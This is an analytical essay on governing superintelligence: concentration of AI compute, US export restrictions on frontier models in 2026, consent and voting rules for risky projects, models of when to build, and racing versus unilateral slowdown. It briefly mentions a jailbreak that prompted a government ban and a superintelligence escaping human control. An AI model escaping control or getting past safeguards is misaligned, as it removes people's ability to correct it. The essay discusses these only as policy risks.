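Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in conventional supercomputing, had marginal shares. Concentration also appears to be growing. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though Epoch AI notes that its data do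 not cover every chip.

Most countries have almost none of the computing power needed for advanced AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites an Oxford analysis in which only 32 countries have data centres suited to advanced AI. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data, which runs to August 2026, shows that the United States and China have nearly all the estimated compute used to train the leading models.

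China's share is small for a supposed partner in a joint monopoly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A comparison of single sites is weak evidence about the two countries' totals, but it is consistent with the other figures. A monopoly held by the United States, or by a few American companies, currently looks more likely than the joint one the founder describes.

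Current spending is likely to preserve the pattern for some years. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, expected in June 2026 that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on AI computing clusters during the year, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. It also called the American lead fragile, because new data centres face political opposition and may not get enough electricity from the grid, and because China and the Gulf states are trying to attract or build more of them.

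Spending on equipment shows who will own it but not who will make money from it. Some of the money goes straight to suppliers. Chips from Nvidia, an American company, account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan therefore shares in the profits and has considerable leverage without having built a leading model. Investors elsewhere can also share in the gains by buying stock, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund has done with Microsoft and Alphabet. Countries that cannot afford such investments have no comparable way to share in the profits.

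### Countries that gain less, or lose

For about fifty years, many poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could reverse this, because countries with skills, compute and sound governance are likely to capture more of the benefits. Poorer countries could still become richer even as they fall further behind. UNDP estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, and it describes an AI credit-scoring system in Mongolia that has led to over $70 million in small loans to nearly 4,000 businesses.

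Some economists think whole countries could end up poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), point out that many developing countries rely on selling labour and natural resources. AI tends to reduce the need for both, which would lower these countries' export earnings. It also favours "winner-takes-all" markets, in which a few very large firms, mostly in rich countries, take most of the profit. A garment worker or call-centre agent could then lose their job even if they had free access to an excellent chatbot.

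When technology harms some people within a country, its government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. The Institute for New Economic Thinking explains that this fails when the losers are entire countries, because their governments cannot tax winners who live elsewhere. Amodei suggests funding a basic income with taxes on AI companies or capital gains, but if the US Treasury collected those taxes, a call-centre agent in Manila who had lost their job would have no claim on them.

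Korinek and Stiglitz analysed economic forces before ChatGPT existed, and UNDP's warning is a forecast, so neither is evidence that AI has already made poor countries poorer. But how much outsiders stand to gain affects how much risk they should accept. In the earlier example, they stood to gain 1 or lose 100, so they should have refused any risk above about 1%. If low prices raised their gain to 20, they could accept up to about 17%, close to the insiders' limit of 20%. If they lost out even when everything went well, as Korinek and Stiglitz fear, they should accept no risk.

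### Who gets the strongest models

Governments have already begun to decide who may use the most capable AI. In the spring of 2026, European banks could not get access to Mythos Preview to test their own systems. Payment Expert (2026) reports that after Washington restricted the model, OpenAI offered the banks GPT-5.5, a less specialised but apparently close replacement. Nordhaus's work would lead one to expect this effect of competition. Meanwhile, the US Treasury was asking for access to Mythos to look for flaws in its own systems, and The Next Web described American policy as restrictive towards other countries and permissive towards the US itself.

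On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to advanced models before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the government could take up to 30 days to review a model, and the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers, Americans included. The company said the government's letter gave no specific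 reason. It believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and argued that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

Some members of Project Glasswing kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview. Techzine reports that Anthropic had also invited ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to join the programme, but that the agency then learned it could no longer have access.

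On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which Quartz (2026) put at 20. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including "global partners who need them".

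Both restrictions were short. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (Axios, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July. The stated reason for both restrictions was security, and ordinary Americans lost access along with everyone else, so they are weak evidence that the United States wants to keep the economic gains of AI for itself.

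They are much better evidence about power. One government withdrew a product from users around the world within hours, and foreign governments had no vote and no obvious way to appeal. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) concluded that other countries should not build their future on American AI. Competition between American companies only partly reduces this dependence. OpenAI could offer European banks a substitute for Anthropic's model in May, but by the end of June OpenAI's own newest model needed the same government's approval. Losing the best model for a few weeks might matter far more if that model were a superintelligence that could do years of research in that time.

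The US government has not explained how it will use this power. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The left-leaning think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It fears that, without public rules or court review, a president could give a new model to one political party before an election and withhold it from the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but Americans, too, could lose out in this way if their country had a monopoly.

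### Benefit, ownership and power

Consumers already share in the gains from today's AI, but it is uncertain whether they would share in the gains from superintelligence. More than a billion people use AI, many of them for free, and prices are falling quickly. Even a monopolist would have commercial reasons to sell medicine and cheap goods abroad. The gains could still go unshared if the builder chose to withhold these products, or if poorer countries lost more in wages and exports than they gained from cheaper products.

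The claim is much stronger for ownership. American companies own most of the compute, China is a distant second, and most other countries have very little. Most Americans would not be owners either. Amodei himself worries that AI could leave the economy stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. In that case, a country's average gain would be a poor guide to how its citizens fared. Deliberate schemes to share the gains could spread them more widely, but the present pattern of ownership would not do so automatically.

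The argument that the gains would be concentrated is strongest for political power. Very few people can decide what the leading models do or who may use them, and most of those people are in one country. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, who is one of them, told an interviewer he was uncomfortable with how much power had become concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident". He also argues that neither companies nor governments should have unchecked control of very powerful AI.

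Power matters so much because whoever has it can take the other gains away. A country that relied on a foreign superintelligence for its medicines, its electricity grid and its defence against hackers might be much richer than it is today, but it would find it very hard to refuse anything the builder's government asked for.

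## What agreement by every country would add and cost

A universal agreement, meaning one that every state has joined, could prohibit superintelligence everywhere, which would leave a forbidden project no country to move to. It could instead require every state's approval before anyone builds superintelligence, which would give a say to everyone the project endangers.

The effect of requiring every country's agreement depends on whether that agreement is needed to prohibit superintelligence or to build it. One refusal would leave developers free to continue in the first case and stop them in the second. Unanimity favours the existing situation, and no international rule currently forbids superintelligence. Requiring it for a prohibition would therefore help developers, which is the opposite of what the founder of YouCongress wants.

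### No refuge

Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if a worldwide prohibition were not tightly enforced everywhere, development could continue in the least cooperative states, or in secret programmes run by countries that had signed.

How much an agreement gains from the last countries to sign depends on whether a superintelligence project could operate there. Most countries have no data centres suited to advanced AI, so for now they could not host such a project. But a company could ship chips and staff to a country with cheap electricity and no rules, and projects will need fewer chips as algorithms improve. The value of universal membership should therefore grow over time. Universal membership would not stop signatories from cheating, which would have to be addressed through verification (the methods by which parties check that others keep an agreement).

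### When one person may put another at risk

The argument from consent belongs to a branch of ethics that asks when people may expose others to danger. Risk analysts usually accept a risk if its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms, no matter who benefits and who is harmed. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects to this using the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will then have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the usual method favours sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him.

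Hansson starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by other people, and concludes that it can be overridden when the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to each person's advantage. A benefit to someone else is not enough, since that would let the strong gamble with the lives of the weak. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it is too strict, because a stranger's driving endangers pedestrians and does nothing for them. Hansson looks at the whole system because people trade different risks as well as imposing the same ones on each other, as drivers do. Someone may live near a factory whose products they never use, while using the products of another factory that endangers somebody else. The system must also give each person at risk a fair share of the advantages. Otherwise, one class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better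 off than it would be outside society.

A superintelligence built by one company or country would fail Hansson's test if its gains were as concentrated as the founder expects. It would also lack the reciprocity that makes driving acceptable, because hardly anyone exposed to the risk could build one themselves. But a builder could in principle pass the test without every government's agreement by sharing the gains fairly, and even a treaty with 193 signatures could fail it if the gains went to a few. Hansson calls the test preliminary and leaves open what counts as equitable, which is the hardest part.

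Hansson rejects actual consent as the test because it would give everyone a veto over everyone else. Any resident could forbid their neighbours to drive or to heat their homes with coal, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". Philosophers have not found an easy way to limit the veto. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that only some risks require consent, and that people who impose a risk sometimes owe compensation if the harm occurs. But any probability chosen to separate the risks that require consent from those that don't looks arbitrary. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, says that attempts to spell out such a right still run into "a series of notorious puzzles".

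The comparison with driving does not settle the question, because driving is a daily activity with limited harm, while building the first superintelligence would be a rare decision by a few actors that might kill everyone. A society could require consent for such decisions without banning cars. Compensation, the usual remedy for imposing a risk without consent, would also be impossible after extinction.

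A more serious difficulty is that a prohibition also harms people. A patient with a fatal disease that a superintelligence might cure has not consented to wait. Hansson points out that actual consent gives little guidance when every option carries some risk and everyone claims the right to avoid the risks that others prefer. Consent therefore cannot settle whether to build superintelligence unless we first assume that not building it is the neutral option.

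### The price of unanimity

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many people should have to agree before a group can act. They considered someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which side they will be on in later votes. Requiring a larger majority reduces the harm that person can expect from decisions made against their will, and requiring unanimity eliminates it. But larger majorities also take more time and effort to reach, and the effort rises steeply near unanimity because every remaining voter becomes indispensable. The best rule minimises the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement, so decisions that could do more harm to those outvoted should need larger majorities.

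Unanimity also causes its own mistakes, which mirror the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five states must all approve a project that is in fact safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If each also has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, the error rates under different rules are as follows.

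| Votes needed to build | Safe project wrongly blocked | Dangerous project wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Requiring five votes instead of four makes approval of a dangerous project much rarer, but it was already very rare, and the change wrongly blocks five times as many safe projects. If safe and dangerous projects are equally common, unanimity does better than four votes only when a dangerous project would do more than about 730 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. Someone who expects extinction could reasonably think the ratio is higher. Like the curse itself, these figures depend on the states judging independently.

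With 193 states, the problem is much worse. Even if each had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe project, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would reject it.

States can also refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to safety. When an agreement needs every signature, even a government that is happy with it can hold out for payment. If each of 193 states demanded 1% of the agreement's value, the demands would total 193% of that value. Buchanan and Tullock counted this sort of bargaining among the main drawbacks of unanimity.

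Requiring every state's consent could make the outcome fairer, even though it would make agreement harder. A poor country could sell its permission to builders for a share of the gains, and few other arrangements would give it so much leverage. However, its government might not pass the payment on, and the toughest bargainers would get more than the neediest. Most treaties avoid the problem of hold-outs by taking effect with fewer members and letting others join later.

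### A supermajority instead

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2015) looked for a voting rule for actions that one country can take alone but that affect every other. His example was cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might cost about $8 billion a year, so a country suffering badly from climate change could do it without help. Weitzman calls the country that wants the most cooling the "free driver", because it can impose its choice on all the others. Economists usually worry instead about free riders, who leave others to pay for something that benefits everyone.

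In a yes-or-no version of the rule, going ahead harms each opponent by *λ*, and holding back harms each supporter by 1 − *λ*. If a share *f* of people are in favour, going ahead is better overall when (1 − *λ*)*f* > *λ*(1 − *f*), which simplifies to *f* > *λ*. The best majority to require is therefore *λ*. If doing too much is three times as bad as doing too little, *λ* is 3/4, and the action should need three-quarters of the votes.

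Weitzman's theorem extends this to decisions about how much to do. Raising the level needs a share *λ* of the votes, while lowering it needs only 1 − *λ*. Suppose five equally populous blocs would like cooling at levels 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10. Without a rule, the bloc that wants 10 imposes it on everyone. With *λ* at 3/4, the vote settles on 1, because 60% of voters want a higher level and 20% want a lower one, short of the 75% and 25% required. That level also minimizes total losses. Weitzman suggests 3/4 "somewhat arbitrarily" for a world assembly with votes in proportion to population, and says that a more cautious person might prefer 4/5.

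If the harm to each opponent of superintelligence were ten times the benefit to each supporter, the required majority would be 10/11, or about 91%. If the harm were a hundred times the benefit, it would be 99%. For catastrophic risks, the rule would therefore require near-unanimity, though one small state could no longer block everyone else.

Several of the model's assumptions fit superintelligence badly. Everyone in the model has the same *λ* and differs only in how much of the action they want, which Weitzman calls "a very strong assumption". But people disagree about how bad the worst outcome of superintelligence would be and how likely it is. Voters in the model can also lower the level later, but voting to do so would achieve nothing once a superintelligence had escaped human control. The rule might work better for reversible steps, such as raising a limit on training compute.

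Weitzman thought free-driver problems were easier to govern than free-rider problems, because countries don't first have to argue over who pays. That advantage mostly disappears for superintelligence. Countries save money by agreeing not to cool the planet, but the United States would give up a large part of its most valuable industry by agreeing not to build superintelligence. It would also have only about 4% of the votes in an assembly weighted by population. China and India, with about a third of humanity, could together block any proposal to go ahead. Weitzman admitted he had no good answer to why countries would accept such limits on their sovereignty.

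### What waiting costs

If a prohibition lasts until the whole world agrees to lift it, people who might have benefited from superintelligence will die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and works out when to operate.

The calculation counts only people alive today. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to 1,400 years. Building immediately, compared with never building, increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that everyone dies. On these assumptions, any risk below 97% is worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the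 limit would be 33%.

The limit is lower when waiting is possible, because safety research can reduce the risk. In this version, an average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of delay. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, another year's wait is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of zero at a starting risk of 5%, about eight months at 20%, and a little over nine years at 50%. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay at 20% grows to 2.6 years.

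Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished superintelligent system. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then wait some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

The case for hurrying depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy and on how widely the gains are shared. Bostrom averages over the world's population and leaves aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country would benefit more. Suppose a person has only a 1% chance of getting the life-extending treatment and otherwise still has 40 years to live. Their life expectancy after a success would be about 54 years, and the highest risk they should accept would fall from 97% to 25%.

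Medical progress without superintelligence would also weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom accepts that a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing could justify a delay of around 50 years, but does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. According to a note at the start of the online version, the paper leaves out other important factors, including the interests of future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the argument for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's model implies that older people should generally be more eager to hurry, but Haggstrom, at 58, worries about being killed by AI before he reaches 65.

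In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a constant annual risk of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is therefore worthwhile if six times the annual risk is less than the growth the AI brings. At a 1% risk, the cost is 6% and the gain 10%, so society should go ahead. At 2%, the cost is 12%, so it should stop at once. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

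As people get richer, an extra dollar is worth less to them and a year of life is worth more, so at some point even a 1% annual risk of extinction is too high. How soon depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls. With a slow decline (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three total risk of extinction. With a faster decline (a risk aversion of 2), it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

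A second version replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. The table shows its results, for a risk aversion of 2, beside Bostrom's simplest ones.

| Model | What a successful AI brings | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Remaining life rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% |
| Bostrom | Remaining life rises from 40 to 60 years | 33% |
| Jones | 10% annual growth, no longer lives | 4.9% |
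| Jones | Unlimited wealth, no longer lives | 7.1% |
| Jones | 10% annual growth, death rate halved | 29% |

In Jones's model, even unlimited wealth could justify a one-time extinction risk of at most about 5%, because money can add only so much to a life. Longer lives could justify a much higher risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave a figure of 5%, but for the risk of a lesser catastrophe under rapid progress.

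Jones also finds that people in poor countries should be more willing to gamble because extra income is worth more to them, but this holds only if they receive the income. Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include this possibility and, after correcting a code error in August 2025, found that some pauses were worthwhile.

The two models show that the harm from slow negotiations depends on what developers may do while the talks continue. Delay adds to the danger if developers may keep building, but if they must stop, people die whom superintelligence might have saved. A rule requiring every state's approval could make that pause permanent. Neither model includes negotiations, so neither shows that a universal agreement would be a mistake.

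### Who controls the enforcer

A body able to stop AI development everywhere would need to know where the world's advanced chips were and how people were using them, and would need some way to act against a state that refused to cooperate. Bostrom worries that such a body could eventually lead to "some sort of global totalitarian system", and that a temporary ban would become permanent, since there would be nowhere left to develop AI. If the officials who decided when to end the ban were always healthy people with decades to live, each generation of them could have its own reasons to wait.

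How much power the body would need depends on the technology. As long as superintelligence requires huge data centres, inspectors could monitor a limited number of buildings and chip factories without watching ordinary people. If it could one day run on home computers, enforcing the ban would take far more intrusive surveillance. A long ban is therefore more dangerous to liberty than a short one, unless it also slows progress in hardware and algorithms. Having no ban may be no better for liberty, because anyone who monopolised superintelligence would have more power than an inspectorate without it.

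Bostrom also sees an advantage in a ban that covers every country. A national ban would probably exempt the armed forces. That exemption could drive AI into secret military programmes and make it easier for a government to seize power at home. A worldwide ban with effective inspections might avoid these risks.

Diplomats faced the same questions about atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of the industry, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the control system was working.

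The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before international controls began. It also refused to give up its veto. American allies had a majority in the UN, so Soviet leaders expected the authority to serve American interests. The Americans did not trust a ban without inspections. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

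The plan failed mainly because the two most important countries could not agree on who should give up their advantage first, and because the Soviet Union, already working on a bomb, did not want to be permanently behind. The number of countries involved mattered less. Negotiations on superintelligence would be easier in one respect, because no one has built it and no one would have to hand it over. But the United States has most of the world's AI compute, and China could fear, as the Soviet Union did, that a freeze would preserve the American lead.

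### Global bodies and public opinion

Nothing as ambitious as the Baruch Plan exists for AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's job is to summarise evidence on non-military AI without telling governments what to do, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Neither can order a developer to stop work. Even so, the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members when the Assembly approved it in February 2026.

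China has proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Premier Li Qiang called for it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at an Asia-Pacific summit that November. China presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries get access to AI. The proposal addresses the division of the gains more directly than the UN panel does, but it is not a plan to prohibit superintelligence.

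Governments could also join a treaty their citizens dislike, or reject one their citizens want. In a YouGov poll in January 2025, 60% of British respondents supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. That is close to the 64% of Americans who wanted to wait for scientific agreement on safety, but the similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the two questions were different and Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, commissioned the British poll.

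In 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries about AI in general. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was about half in the United States and Italy but 16% in South Korea. Pew did not survey China, and people can be uneasy about AI without supporting a prohibition. The survey is more informative about whom people would trust to decide. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

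## What one developer or country can achieve by slowing down alone

Unilateral restraint means that one developer or country slows or stops without a promise that others will. It is the quickest remedy available, because a developer can slow down without a treaty, a vote or anyone's permission. Anthropic began trying a mild version in the autumn of 2026. How much unilateral restraint achieves depends on why the others are racing and how far behind they are.

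### Why developers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams has an ability, *c*, that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is large, ability usually decides the winner, but when it is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

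Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. Hostility ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely by *ε* if it wins, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or choose complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two fully hostile teams and *μ* at 1, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance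 of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own ability, and when all the teams know each other's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with *μ* set to 1.

| Hostility | Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
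| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility makes the race safer in every case. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With *μ* at 6 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

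Risk rises when teams know their own or each other's abilities, because a team that is weak takes chances to make up for it, and so does a leader with a close rival. If all abilities are public and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, it can set its safety level no higher than *Δ*/*e*, because above that the second team would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 against a fully hostile rival (*e* = 1) and 0.6 against one half as hostile (*e* = 0.5).

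The percentages depend on made-up values for the teams' abilities, so only the direction of each effect is informative. The model covers only knowledge about ability, so its result is not an argument against letting outsiders check a rival's precautions. A more important limit is that no team in the model can decide not to build.

### When each side would stop if the other did

Two developers that can each race or stop might be in either of two situations. The table ranks the outcomes for one of them, with 4 as the best.

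| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It stops and the other races | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to stop unless someone can enforce it. In an assurance game, each side would stop if it were confident that the other would too. Suppose a side assigns a value of 4 to both stopping, 3 to racing alone, 2 to both racing, and 1 to stopping alone. It should then stop whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to stop. Stopping alone and being left behind might be much worse, though. If that outcome were worth −5, the required confidence would rise to 87.5%.

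The two games differ only in whether a side would rather race alone or have both stop, and this depends largely on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. In the earlier example, the gamble was worth taking for the builder's country if the chance of catastrophe was no more than 60%. A government that put the risk below that would be in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that put it higher would prefer both sides to stop. Evidence about the danger can therefore turn one game into the other. A government that thought disaster almost certain would stop even if its rival did not, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of any country that understands the threat.

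Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China are in an assurance game, because a race to superintelligence defeats itself. In their view, racing becomes more dangerous as the expected gains from winning grow. A government has a strong reason to race if it believes that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but a rival that shares this belief would have reason to attack before it lost. A hurried project is also more likely to lose control of what it builds. If it kept control, it would put so much power in so few hands that it could end democracy at home.

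This is persuasive if both governments accept all of it. A government that thought alignment was easy, and that its rival would not dare to attack, would still want to race. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report by a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group assumed that world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating in reasonable time. It concluded that a pause of at least a decade would then be feasible, though leaders may not have these preferences.

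### What a lead buys

A developer that is ahead can slow down for a while without losing first place. Suppose it leads by *L* months over a follower that moves at the leader's normal pace. If the leader slows to a fraction *r* of that pace, the gap shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month, and the follower catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. By then the leader has given up (1 − *r*) × *L*/(1 − *r*) = *L* months of progress, however much it slowed. With a three-month lead, for example, the follower catches up after three months if the leader stops and after six if it halves its pace, and the leader gives up three months of progress in either case.

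| Leader's pace | Months until the follower catches up | Months of progress the leader makes | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 3 | 0 | 3 months |
| Half speed | 6 | 3 | 3 months |
| 90% of full speed | 30 | 27 | 3 months |

If a developer with a three-month lead drops to half speed, it spends six months on work that would normally take three, and by then the follower has caught up. The follower then sets the pace, and further restraint by the old leader delays nothing. Slowing down more gently makes the lead last longer but does not add any delay. If the leader would reach superintelligence before the follower caught up, the delay is shorter than the lead. For example, a developer two months of progress away from superintelligence would delay it by only two months by going at half speed.

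Since the total is fixed, it matters a lot when a developer uses it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous AI might behave. He says slowing down "felt like trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria", but that there is a great deal to learn from current models. Bostrom prefers waiting until late for similar reasons.

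The blogger Scott Alexander takes this further in a fallback he calls Plan C. According to Vitalik Buterin's summary in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the companies most concerned about alignment would race to build as large a lead as possible, then pause together just before AI became dangerously superintelligent. They would use the lead to make one system safe and release it just before anyone else caught up. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects that this is functionally the same as the plan of people who want America to win. Every side believes it is the good side, so if the good side is supposed to race, everybody will. The plan also depends on the companies recognising the last safe moment and stopping when they reach it.

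### When followers copy the leader

Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff and sometimes train their models on the outputs of its models, which is called distillation. If the leader slows down, they therefore slow down too, which the calculation so far leaves out. If a share *k* of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, the delay grows from *L* to *L*/(1 − *k*). A three-month lead allows a six-month delay when half of the follower's progress comes from copying, and a follower that could only copy would never overtake the leader.

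Slowing down could also speed up a rival, if the leader's researchers, customers and investors moved to it. With *k* at −0.5, a three-month lead would allow a delay of only two months. Since nobody knows *k* well, a three-month lead might allow anywhere from two months of delay to six or more.

Estimates of the current gaps vary with what people measure. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average gap at about four months in September. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in hacking and other security skills. Amodei says American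 companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

These figures mostly compare public models, and the leading companies' unreleased models may put them further ahead. Test scores may also overstate how capable a follower is if it has copied the leader's answers without acquiring all of the leader's ability.

How much a developer or country can achieve by slowing down alone depends on its lead over the nearest developer that does not slow down. If one American company slows down, its nearest rivals include other American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. If every American developer slowed down together, the nearest follower would be Chinese, and the lead would be between three months and a year. The United States might lengthen that lead by restricting China's access to chips.

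### The first attempt, in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei estimated that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. That is about four to eight times as long as Raschka's 93-day gap, so on these figures no American company could gain that much time by slowing down alone.

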